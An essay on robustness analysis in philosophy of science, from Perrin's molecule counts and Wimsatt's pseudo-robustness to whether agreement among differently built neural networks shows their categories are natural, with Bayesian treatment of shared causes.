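# Robustness analysis across varied learners: what their agreement shows about the world

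## The argument from agreement among different methods

Robustness analysis tests a result by checking whether it persists when the method of obtaining it changes. A result that several independent methods reach is more likely to be real than one that only a single method reaches, because a flaw in one method could produce a false result. Philosophers of science have studied this reasoning since the 1960s, mostly in measurement and mathematical modelling. It also applies to artificial neural networks. Networks that differ in design and training often sort their inputs in similar ways, which raises the question of whether these divisions exist in the world or only in the networks.

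### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Physicists and chemists argued for most of the nineteenth century over whether atoms and molecules, which nobody could see, exist or merely make calculation easier. The French physicist Jean Perrin ended the dispute between 1908 and 1913. The best-known part of his case was a list of thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. A mole is a fixed quantity for each substance, such as 4 grams of helium or 18 grams of water.

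One of the thirteen methods uses the helium atoms that radium emits as it decays. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted these atoms electrically, each one registering as the jerk of a needle, and found that a gram of radium emits about 34 billion per second, or roughly 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year. Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood measured the volume of the gas and found that a gram of radium yields about 39 cubic millimetres of helium in a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres under standard conditions, some 574,000 times that volume, so a mole must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

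Calculations from the viscosity of gases, which don't involve radium, also give 62 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. The spectrum of light inside a hot furnace gives 64 × 10²², and the random motion of particles suspended in a liquid, Perrin's speciality, gives 65 to 69 × 10²². The values from all thirteen methods range from 60 to 75 × 10²².

If there were no molecules, it would be hard to explain why these numbers match. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the usual illustration. Several witnesses tell the same story, and nobody has coached or bribed them or let them hear one another. It would be a strange coincidence if they had all made it up. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, present the reasoning as a no-miracles argument: the agreement would be a miracle if the hypothesis were false, and miracles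 are poor explanations, so there are strong grounds to think the hypothesis true.

Several things besides the agreement itself strengthened the argument. As Coko points out, the agreement was numerical, and it was close given how far apart the values might have been. In 1908, measurements of the electron's charge at the Cavendish Laboratory had narrowed Avogadro's number only to between 43 and 96 × 10²². The methods also rested on different theories. Most of the experimenters worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures towards an expected value. When discordant results appeared, Perrin resolved them.

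Philosophers still disagree about what Perrin's results proved. In Coko's summary, Robert Hudson holds that Perrin had one very reliable method and used it to check the rest, while Bas van Fraassen denies that Perrin established the existence of molecules at all. Perrin saw room for that denial, noting that anyone who dislikes invisible entities can eliminate Avogadro's number from the thirteen equations and keep twelve that connect only observable things, such as the glow of a furnace and the spread of specks in water. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why these twelve connections between apparently unrelated phenomena hold. The agreement was excellent evidence that molecules exist, but rather worse evidence for the value of Avogadro's number. The modern value is 60.2 × 10²², and eleven of Perrin's thirteen values lie above it, with the whole list averaging about 66 × 10²².

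### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, applied the same idea to theories. By his estimate, a faithful model of several species evolving together would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations, and many of its parameters would take a lifetime each to measure. Biologists therefore use simplified models, which all contain assumptions known to be false. To tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the false assumptions, Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result on which such models agree a robust theorem.

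Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments and gave every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. A second had a continuum of environments and fixed only the area under the curve. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with one gene in two variants. All three supported the claim.

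Beside it he set a claim that does not survive, namely that species with a high rate of increase *r* have smaller populations on average. It follows from the standard equation for population growth,

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

where *x* is the population and *K* the number that the environment can support. It also follows from a quite different-looking model of many predators and prey. But Levins traced both results to a single quirk: in the models a high *r* speeds the crash of an overgrown population as well as the recovery of a small one, and nobody had meant *r* to do that. Subtract a term *px* for deaths from outside predators, and the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*. The two models had agreed because they shared a defect.

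Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, borrowed the word "robust" and extended it to senses, instruments, experiments and theories. His procedure is to derive, identify or measure a thing in several independent ways, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the sameness extends and what it depends on, and explain where it breaks down. Whatever stays the same is robust, and Wimsatt proposed robustness as the criterion people use to tell what is real from what is an artefact. For example, sight and touch locate the edges of a table in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. He thought it was no accident that seventeenth-century philosophers assigned shape, which more than one sense can detect, to the object, and colour, which only sight can detect, to the perceiver.

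The criterion is attractive because no single method has to be trustworthy. The chance that all the methods err together shrinks with each independent method added. This matters most in fields without a gold standard. Wimsatt quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who complained that his discipline had "only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". Scientists seem to accept the criterion too. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) report in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* that reviewers often hold up a paper until a further method gives the same result. The criterion is still fallible. In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen treats robustness as a source of justification that comes in degrees. Scientists have many independent ways to measure temperature and very few to detect the Higgs boson, which gives them better grounds for believing in temperature but does not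 make it more real.

### Illusory robustness

This argument depends on the methods being independent, as Wimsatt knew. Investigators who wrongly assume independence get what he called illusory robustness, or pseudo-robustness, which is agreement that looks like support from several sources but comes from a shared cause.

His case was group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups over others, not only some individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had produced a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it matters only in rare circumstances. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and some were sceptical, which made the agreement more impressive. Then Michael Wade experimented on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he re-examined the twelve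 models, he found five widely used assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was biologically false, and each by itself worked strongly against group selection. One of them, for example, let groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction matter far more to selection.

Wimsatt attributed the false assumptions to habits of reductionist research, particularly the habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. A shared cause like this is hard to find because it will not appear in a list of the models' differences.

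Instruments can also fail together. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, under both light and electron microscopes and with several methods of preparing the sample. Stegenga and Menon recount that one of these biologists, Fitz-James, argued from this agreement that mesosomes were real, and that biochemists went on to purify them and look for their function. New preparation methods later helped persuade most scientists that mesosomes are artefacts.

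### Three meanings of "robust"

A measurement is called robust when different instruments give it, a theoretical result when different models yield it, and a system when it withstands disturbance, as an organism may survive a mutation or a power grid the loss of a line. *Wimsatt and the robustness family* (Calcott 2011) finds three distinct conceptions in Wimsatt's work alone, and *Some varieties of robustness* (Woodward 2006) warns against using arguments that support one notion to support another. The warning is apt, because agreement among instruments may well be evidence that something exists, while a power grid's surviving a storm is not. Agreement among models is an intermediate case, and *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) reviews a long dispute over whether it is evidence at all.

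In machine learning, "robustness" usually means withstanding disturbance. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define it as the relative stability of one thing under particular changes to another, and their main concern is whether a single model still performs well when the data change. They add that engineers with several different models typically merge them to get better predictions and do not examine what the models have in common. Questions about natural categories require that examination. For this purpose, a neural network is partly an instrument, because it takes in data from the world, and partly a model, because its builder's assumptions shape the outcome. Robustness of measurement and robustness of derivation are therefore both relevant, but resistance to disturbance is not.

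### Learners and their representations

A learner is a system that forms internal representations from data. Four things specify it:

- Its sensors determine what can reach it. A camera delivers a grid of coloured dots and a microphone a wave of changing pressure, while a language model receives only text.
- Its training data are the particular photographs, recordings or sentences from which it learns.
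- Its objective is the quantity that training improves. One learner may have to predict the next word of a sentence, and another to match two views of one image, so that two croppings of the same photograph produce similar outputs.
- Its architecture is the arrangement of its computing units. A convolutional network scans an image through small windows and so combines neighbouring dots first, whereas a transformer lets distant parts of the input influence one another from the start.

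Training usually starts from random numerical settings and adjusts them in small steps that tend to improve the objective. An experimenter can change any one of the four parts while holding the others fixed.

A trained learner assigns a list of numbers to each input. This list is its representation of the input, and inputs that it treats as alike get lists that are close together. Real lists often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea, because two numbers can be plotted as a point on paper. Suppose three learners place photographs of a tabby cat, a black cat and a black lorry as follows.

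| | Tabby cat | Black cat | Black lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (6, 5) |
| Learner B | (8, 2) | (8, 4) | (0, 12) |
| Learner C | (1, 1) | (6, 5) | (6, 4) |

Learner A puts the two cats 1 unit apart, with the lorry 5.7 units from the nearer cat. Learner B gives every photograph different coordinates from A, but its arrangement is A's rotated by a quarter turn, doubled in size and shifted, so every distance is exactly twice as long. Learner C puts the tabby exactly where A does but puts the black cat next to the black lorry. A category here is a cluster of inputs that lie near one another and far from the rest, so A and B have a category of cats, while C has a category of black things.

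### The argument and where it can fail

The argument about learners can now be set out in the same form as the argument about molecules:

1. Learners that differ in their sensors, training data, objectives and architectures arrive at the same categories.
2. The best explanation of this agreement is that the categories follow divisions in the structure of the world.
3. So these categories are natural: they belong to the structure of the world and not only to that of the learners using them.

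The conclusion does not follow deductively from the premises, because the best available explanation of a fact can still be false. But the premises are a more serious problem.

The word "same" in premise 1 is harder to apply to representations than to Perrin's results. His methods gave numbers in a common unit, so 62 and 64 could be compared without a theory. Representations have no common unit. Learners A and B disagree about every photograph when compared coordinate by coordinate, but agree perfectly when compared by relative distances. Saying that two learners have arrived at the same categories therefore requires a similarity measure, a formula that scores how alike two sets of representations are. Under a lenient measure, almost any learners may count as agreeing, while under a strict one, even learners that any sensible person would call alike may not. The choice of measure can therefore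 settle whether premise 1 is true before the experiment starts.

Premise 1 also requires that the learners differ in relevant ways. If ten networks with different architectures all learned from the same photographs under the same objective, their agreement may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Stegenga and Menon distinguish two kinds of independence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent when they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are probabilistically independent, conditional on the hypothesis, when someone who already knew that the hypothesis was true would learn nothing about one result from hearing the other. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence is not enough for an argument from agreement, though many philosophers have assumed that it is. If they are right, listing the differences between two architectures does not establish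 the independence that the argument needs.

Finally, shared causes threaten premise 2. Even when the learners are very different and their agreement is genuine, something other than the structure of the world may explain it. Freiesleben and Grote mention a network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using incidental details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. If two networks with entirely different designs had been trained on those X-rays, both might have learned to sort patients by the hooks. Their agreement would then have been evidence about how the hospitals took their X-rays, not about lungs. The same problem may arise on a larger scale in much of the material that networks learn from, since people chose what to photograph, how to frame it and what to write underneath.

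The comparison with Perrin is weakest on the independence of the methods. Most of the experimenters who measured Avogadro's number did not know what the others had found. People who build neural networks read the same papers, download the same datasets and start from one another's code. A habit they share could make their networks agree, just as a shared habit produced agreement among the twelve models of group selection.

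## Deciding what it would mean for a category to be natural

Ecologists group animals into predators and prey, which puts a lion with a shark, while evolutionary biologists group them by descent, which puts the lion with the domestic cat. Neither scheme is a mistake, but whether either is natural depends on what "natural" means. The word has at least four relevant meanings. It can mean that the division exists whatever anyone's interests are, that it suits many different inquirers, that it captures what separate parts of the world have in common, or merely that it is a regularity of the data. The same experiment can strongly support one of these claims and have little bearing on another, so an investigator has to choose the claim before treating any agreement between learners as evidence for it.

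### Divisions that do not depend on anyone's interests

Realists about natural kinds hold that some groupings reflect the structure of the natural world and do not depend on what people want or do. *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019) describes this independence as a standard requirement and objects to it, because many successful scientific classifications do depend on human thought and action. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, makes the requirement more precise by imagining that human beings had different interests and abilities while the rest of the universe stayed exactly as it is. For a realist, the natural kinds outside the human domain would not change. The members of a kind may still owe their existence to people, as some particles exist only in supercolliders, but the fact that they belong together must not depend on people.

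Franklin-Hall doubts that anyone could discover such kinds except by luck. Scientists' categories depend partly on what they want to predict and explain. If early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number, a possibility Franklin-Hall takes from the philosopher Robin Hendry. Chemists who cared only about what happens in a centrifuge might have sorted substances by density. If interests shape the categories but don't help determine the natural kinds, it is hard to see why the two should match.

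A scientist who wants to know every detail of every individual would adopt categories that look peculiar to us, and so would one who cares only about the coarsest patterns. Both would succeed by their own standards, so neither would get any warning that the categories were wrong. This counts against a possible realist reply, that the wrong interests would eventually lead to failed predictions.

Experiments on learners bear on this argument because a learner's objective is roughly like a scientist's interests, and an experimenter can change it. If learners with very different objectives all form the same category, then no single objective is responsible for it, and people would have needed less luck to find it. This isn't enough to establish realism, because every learner still had some objective, and the category may simply be useful to anything that has to make predictions. The learners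 would agree just as much in that case, so adding more of them doesn't help to distinguish it from realism.

### From robust evidence to reality

Eronen is more optimistic, and holds that robust evidence justifies belief in a thing's reality. How robust the evidence is depends on the methods scientists have at the time. A thing's role in explanations counts, along with the ways of detecting it. Robustness is sufficient for some justification but not necessary, since a single extremely reliable method might be enough.

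One of Eronen's examples is a category of retinal cells. In the late 1960s, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick found a few cells in the cat's retina that responded slowly to light and fired faster the brighter it was. They positively identified only three among hundreds, and thought it "obviously risky" to conclude that these cells formed a distinct category. Much later, other researchers found rare cells in the mammalian retina that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond to light even without input from the rods and cones. These are very likely the same cells. Neuroscientists can now stain them for the pigment, record from them individually and disable the relevant gene, and the cells help explain how the body's clock stays in step with day and night. Although the cells existed in 1969, nobody then had much justification for believing that they formed a category.

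This is close to what one would want from learners, provided they all pick out the same thing. Eronen makes a related point about genes. Biologists define "gene" in several ways, but the definitions pick out different things, so having many of them doesn't make genes any more robust. Similarly, if ten networks each have something like a category of dogs but the boundary is in a different place in each, having ten of them doesn't make the category any more robust.

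Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, is an awkward case because they seemed to have several ways of detecting it. Eronen replies that these methods shared unsupported assumptions or had other flaws, so phlogiston was never really robust. Eronen also argues that even if phlogiston was slightly robust, oxygen soon became much more so. The first reply is probably correct, but it would have been little use to a chemist at the time, who could not have known which assumptions would turn out to be bad.

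Stegenga and Menon are more cautious. They prove that independent evidence of the right sort raises the probability of a hypothesis, but they see a "wide gulf" between raising its probability and warranting realism about it. A hypothesis that rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent is five times as probable as before but still 95 per cent likely to be false. Eronen could accept this, since a low degree of justification isn't enough for belief. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence there is.

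However, more evidence would not close the gap for natural kinds. Eronen's claim is about what people are justified in believing to be real given current science, which Eronen separates from the question of what the world is ultimately like, independent of minds. An antirealist could accept most of the account by replacing belief in the thing with acceptance of a theory that fits the observations. Robust evidence can show that the retinal cells exist and share a pigment, but whether they form a category in nature or only in neuroscientists' classifications is a further question.

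### Categories that suit many inquirers

Franklin-Hall's own account lets natural kinds depend on people, but tries to keep that dependence as small as possible. Suppose natural kinds were just the categories that best serve human aims. Then if people wanted only to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects would absurdly form a natural kind. Counting only scientific aims, such as prediction and explanation, rules out this example but leaves a milder version of the problem. Animals of different species that live in the same place can have more similar tooth wear than members of one species. Scientists who studied only tooth wear would therefore need different categories from ours, and those categories would be the natural kinds.

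Franklin-Hall therefore identifies natural kinds with "categorical bottlenecks", categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most neighbouring agents, meaning possible inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. A category need not be the best one for each agent. Many purposes lead to the same few categories, hence the name. Constellations do not qualify, because people could have divided the night sky differently and navigated just as well, and inquirers who grew up with another division would prefer their own.

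Two features of the world make bottlenecks possible. First, properties come in clusters, so inquirers interested in different properties of birds, for example, will often arrive at the same grouping. Second, some things help explain many others. Neurons contribute to many kinds of behaviour in animals from snails to seals, so scientists trying to explain quite different behaviour would still need the category of neurons.

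Under this definition, agreement among learners is almost the same thing as naturalness, so we don't need to infer a hidden fact behind it. Learners with different objectives and architectures are a sample of possible agents, and a category that serves most of them well meets the definition, at least for that sample.

The sample may still be a bad one. Franklin-Hall's range of agents is centred on human inquirers, and people decide how far it extends. A thousand networks that learn to label the same photographs cover a tiny part of that range. A network that only predicts the next word may fall outside it, since Franklin-Hall's agents are scientific inquirers. A category that serves such networks but no human inquirer would at best be what Franklin-Hall calls neutral, meaning it serves either us or some group of our neighbours, but not both.

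The definition also requires that a category serve the agents well, but learners might share a category that doesn't help them. An experimenter could check whether a shared category helps by removing it from each learner and seeing if the learner's predictions get worse.

Franklin-Hall accepts that naturalness still depends on us, since people choose the range of inquirers, but gives a practical reason for wanting such categories anyway. Scientists' interests will change, and many of the neighbouring agents are future scientists, so categories that suit a wide range of inquirers are more likely to stay useful.

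### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical definition that doesn't mention anyone's aims. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents can make identical predictions with quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that its latent is a function of the other's, so that knowing the other's value is enough to work out its own.

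Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent over them if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to determine Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂) are both at most some small number ε, where H(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁.

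Suppose that a tank of water is equally likely to be at 18°C or 20°C, and that many thermometers measure it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2°C. Let *X*₁ be one batch of 100 readings and *X*₂ another. High readings in the first batch are a reason to expect high readings in the second, unless you already know the temperature. In that case the first batch gives no further information about the second, because the errors are independent. So the temperature satisfies mediation.

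Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. Guessing the temperature from a single reading, by checking which side of 19 degrees it falls on, gives the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time. The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, so a guess based on it is wrong about once in 3.5 million times. The temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two batches, although it is nowhere near one over two single readings.

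The temperature is a better latent than the alternatives because it captures exactly what the batches share. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't explain the correlation between the batches. The temperature together with the first thermometer's error does explain the correlation, but the second batch contains no information about that error.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

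The "if" half holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part, so Bob's latent must determine it. If Bob tracks the temperature and the first thermometer's error, for instance, he can get Alice's latent by ignoring the error. For the "only if" half, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about it from *X*₂. He could equally use *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels.

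The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem can fail when its premise about predictions is only approximately true. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a cable that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so that the output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability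 distributions are, they differ by only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

Some readers of the counterexample replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds as far as they can tell, and that networks trained on similar data wouldn't differ in this way. That may be so, but it is an assumption the theorem doesn't include. Trained networks also seldom meet the theorem's premise as stated. A language model and an image network don't have the same observables, and the theorem also requires agents to agree on how to divide the observables into parts.

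Noise is another difficulty. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two copies of a coin toss, where one copy is replaced by a fresh toss 1 per cent of the time. The copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but if two people each had one copy, they could no longer work out anything from their copies, apart from a constant, that was guaranteed to match. So in a noisy world natural latents are nearly always approximate.

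How good the approximation can be depends on how much detail the latent contains. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out the case of a die of unknown bias that two people roll separately. However long the first person's run is, an equally long second run adds about half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. Similarly, if a tank could be at any temperature, a second batch of readings always adds information. One batch locates the temperature to within about 0.2 degrees, and two batches to within about 0.14. The tank with two possible temperatures didn't have this problem because the readings only had to distinguish between those two. Coarse categories are generally much better candidates for natural latents than fine ones.

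The definition applies to categories as well as to quantities like temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests taking several random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Each set is large enough to give a good estimate of what dogs are generally like, and someone who already knew that would learn little about one set from another. The general properties of dogs are therefore approximately a natural latent over the sets.

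The theorem shows that if a category is a natural latent, then agents that satisfy the premises can translate it into one another's terms. But five learners could share a category that isn't a natural latent. For example, all five might track the first thermometer's error if the same engineer had built them. Agreement is still some evidence that a category is natural, since one would expect agreement if it were. An investigator can also test this more directly, without a second learner, by checking whether each part of the data is enough to recover the category and whether the parts are still correlated once the category is known.

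### Regularities of the training data

The weakest claim is that a category is a real regularity in the learners' training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses this claim in connection with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks grow more alike because they are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren point out that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

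The two readings are easy to confuse. In describing the stronger view, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) equates objective reality with the process that generates the data. But the process that generates a collection of photographs includes the photographers, so if people usually photograph dogs on grass, that habit is part of what the learners model. Even the modest claim needs care, because similar architectures might produce agreement that depends little on the data.

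Natural latents have this problem too, because a latent is natural relative to a probability distribution. If each hospital's X-ray machine gives its images a characteristic brightness, every patch of an image may reveal which hospital the image came from. The hospital could then be part of a natural latent over the patches.

Landau and Keren's main criticism is that similarity between representations doesn't settle what they represent. They draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The same state also occurs whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and sometimes when the person sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't explain why the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, rather than correctly representing "dog, or horse in poor light".

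The same problem arises for networks. Two networks might arrange a set of photographs in exactly the same way, with one tight cluster that an experimenter labels "dogs". The cluster might also correspond to furry things on grass, or to pictures that people tend to caption with the word "dog". If these descriptions all fit the same photographs, the similarity between the networks gives no reason to prefer one description over the others.

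Landau and Keren think the most promising answers are based on function. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on how it helps the system succeed, and a system can acquire such functions by learning as well as by evolution. To find out what a network's cluster represents, one would therefore have to study how the later parts of the network use it.

This criticism seems right, but agreement still has some value. Two networks that arrange photographs alike divide those photographs in the same way, even if nobody yet knows how to describe the division. The criticism matters less for a claim about the data, which an investigator can state in terms of the photographs alone. Any claim about dogs needs separate evidence that the division the networks share is between dogs and other things.

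| Meaning of "natural" | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The division exists whatever anyone's interests are | No single learner's objective or design is responsible for the category | Whether the category is only useful to anything that makes predictions |
| Categorical bottleneck | Nearly the whole claim, for the range of learners in the experiment | Whether the range is wide enough and close enough to human inquirers, and whether the category serves the learners well |
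| Natural latent | Some support, since agreement is expected among agents that share predictions about the same observables | Whether mediation and redundancy hold, and whether the learners really share those predictions |
| Regularity of the training data | Strong support, if the learners' design does not explain the agreement | Whether the category exists outside the data, and what it is a category of |

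## How much agreement should raise confidence

Once an investigator has defined "natural", they can use probability theory to work out how much agreement among learners should raise confidence that a category is natural. The amount depends less on how many learners agree than on the ways they could all agree by mistake.

### Chains and cables

Wimsatt took his calculation from reliability theory, which engineers use to build dependable machines out of undependable parts. He started with an argument in which every step has to be right. If each step is wrong with probability *p*, and errors in different steps are independent, then all *n* steps are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even when *p* is 1 per cent, an argument of a hundred steps is free of error 37 per cent of the time.

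Now suppose there are *n* separate routes to the conclusion, any one of which is enough. The conclusion loses all its support only if every route fails, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ if each fails with probability *p*. If each route fails 30 per cent of the time, three routes all fail about once in 37 times, and five routes about once in 412. Adding even a poor route helps, and the conclusion is always more secure than the best single route. Wimsatt quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wanted reasoning to be like a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain.

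The figure *p*ⁿ, here once in 412, is the probability that all five methods would mislead us, not the probability that the conclusion is false after they have agreed on it. Calculating the second probability also requires knowing how often the methods agree when the conclusion is true and how plausible the conclusion was beforehand.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose an investigator has a list of candidate categories, of which one in ten is natural. A learner finds a category if one of its clusters matches the category by a similarity measure the investigator chose in advance. Each learner finds a category with probability 0.9 if it is natural and 0.3 if it is not. These figures are invented for illustration.

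The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For one learner that finds the category it is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. When one learner finds the category, they rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25.

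Write *H* for the hypothesis that the category is natural. If the learners' results are independent given *H*, the probability that five learners all find a natural category is 0.9⁵. If their results are also independent given that *H* is false, the probability that all five find a category that isn't natural is 0.3⁵, which is Wimsatt's *p*ⁿ. The ratio for all five is then

0.9⁵/0.3⁵ = (0.9/0.3)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243.

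The odds rise to 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, and the probability to about 0.96. That is high, but the remaining chance of error is 1 in 28, much larger than 1 in 412.

Ratios grow quickly when multiplied. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives the example of a study with a ratio of 16. One independent replication brings the ratio to 256, enough to raise a claim's probability from about 7 per cent to 95 per cent.

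The independence that this requires is the conditional kind. To someone who doesn't know whether the category is natural, one learner's success should still make another's more likely. In the example it raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.45, because it makes it more likely that there is something to find. Stegenga and Menon set out four conditions for the conditional probabilistic independence of two results *E*₁ and *E*₂:

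1. P(*H* | *E*₁) > P(*H*)
2. P(*H* | *E*₂) > P(*H*)
3. P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*)
4. P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not *H*) = P(*E*₁ | not *H*) × P(*E*₂ | not *H*)

When all four conditions hold, the two results together support *H* more than either does alone. Conditions 1 and 2 imply that each result has a likelihood ratio above 1. Conditions 3 and 4 imply that the joint ratio is the product of the two, which is larger than either because both are above 1.

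Methods can meet these conditions and still have much in common. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods ever rest on entirely separate theories. But a shared assumption matters only if it might be false. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, for instance, which is so well established that there is almost no chance it makes both of them unreliable.

### The ceiling set by a shared cause

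Now suppose that for 20 per cent of the categories that aren't natural, a feature of the training data draws every learner towards them. For example, photographers might always put certain unrelated objects against the same background. Each learner has a 0.9 probability of finding each of these categories, and a 0.15 probability of finding each of the other 80 per cent.

A single learner looks exactly as it did before, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. Investigators who measured each learner's error rate separately would notice nothing. With *n* learners, however, the probability that all of them find a category that isn't natural is no longer 0.3ⁿ but

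0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.15ⁿ.

Dividing 0.9ⁿ by this sum gives the likelihood ratio:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)ⁿ).

| Learners that all find the category | Ratio if independent | Probability that it is natural | Ratio with the shared cause | Probability that it is natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.75 | 4.9 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
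| 10 | 59,049 | 0.9998 | 5.0 | 0.36 |

As *n* grows, (1/6)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/0.2 = 5. Adding more learners of this kind cannot raise the ratio above 5, so the probability that the category is natural cannot exceed 0.36.

Of 10,000 candidate categories, 1,000 are natural, 1,800 have the shared cause and 7,200 have neither. All five learners will find about 590 of the natural categories, about 1,063 of those with the shared cause, and on average less than one of the remaining 7,200. Agreement therefore rules out coincidence almost completely, but the ratio of natural to shared-cause categories is still 1,000 to 1,800, the same as before training.

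A sixth learner of the same kind would make almost no difference. Suppose instead that the shared cause does not affect the sixth learner, perhaps because that learner learned from different data. It finds a category that isn't natural with probability 0.15, whether or not the cause is present. Its ratio is 0.9/0.15 = 6, and because its result is independent of the others', the ratios multiply. The combined ratio rises from about 5 to about 30, and the probability from 0.36 to 0.77. By itself, this learner would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, higher than any number of learners like the first five could.

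Part of its advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes. If it made as many as each of the others, finding 30 per cent of the categories that aren't natural, but was still unaffected by the shared cause, it would bring the total ratio to 15 and the probability to about 0.63.

These results depend on several assumptions. There is only one shared cause, and it acts on all of the first five learners or on none. The learners' results are independent, given whether the category is natural and whether the cause is present. The cause leads learners to a category as reliably as a real division does, and it has no effect when the category is natural. The cause does not affect the sixth learner, which would be the hardest assumption to establish in practice.

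A similar ceiling applied to one of the most important papers in genetics. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA is the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into virulent ones. Stegenga and Menon relate that the paper had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption, molecular weight and response to enzymes. Critics replied that all the analyses relied on the same purification procedure. Chemical tests of the time could miss a protein content of up to 5 per cent, and that protein might have caused the change in the bacteria. A seventh analysis of the same sample wouldn't have answered this objection. The substance was indeed DNA, so a shared weakness can limit how much agreement proves even when the conclusion is true.

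The same caution applies when people consult several AI systems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family or a source of documents may provide much less independent information than you would expect from three separate messages.

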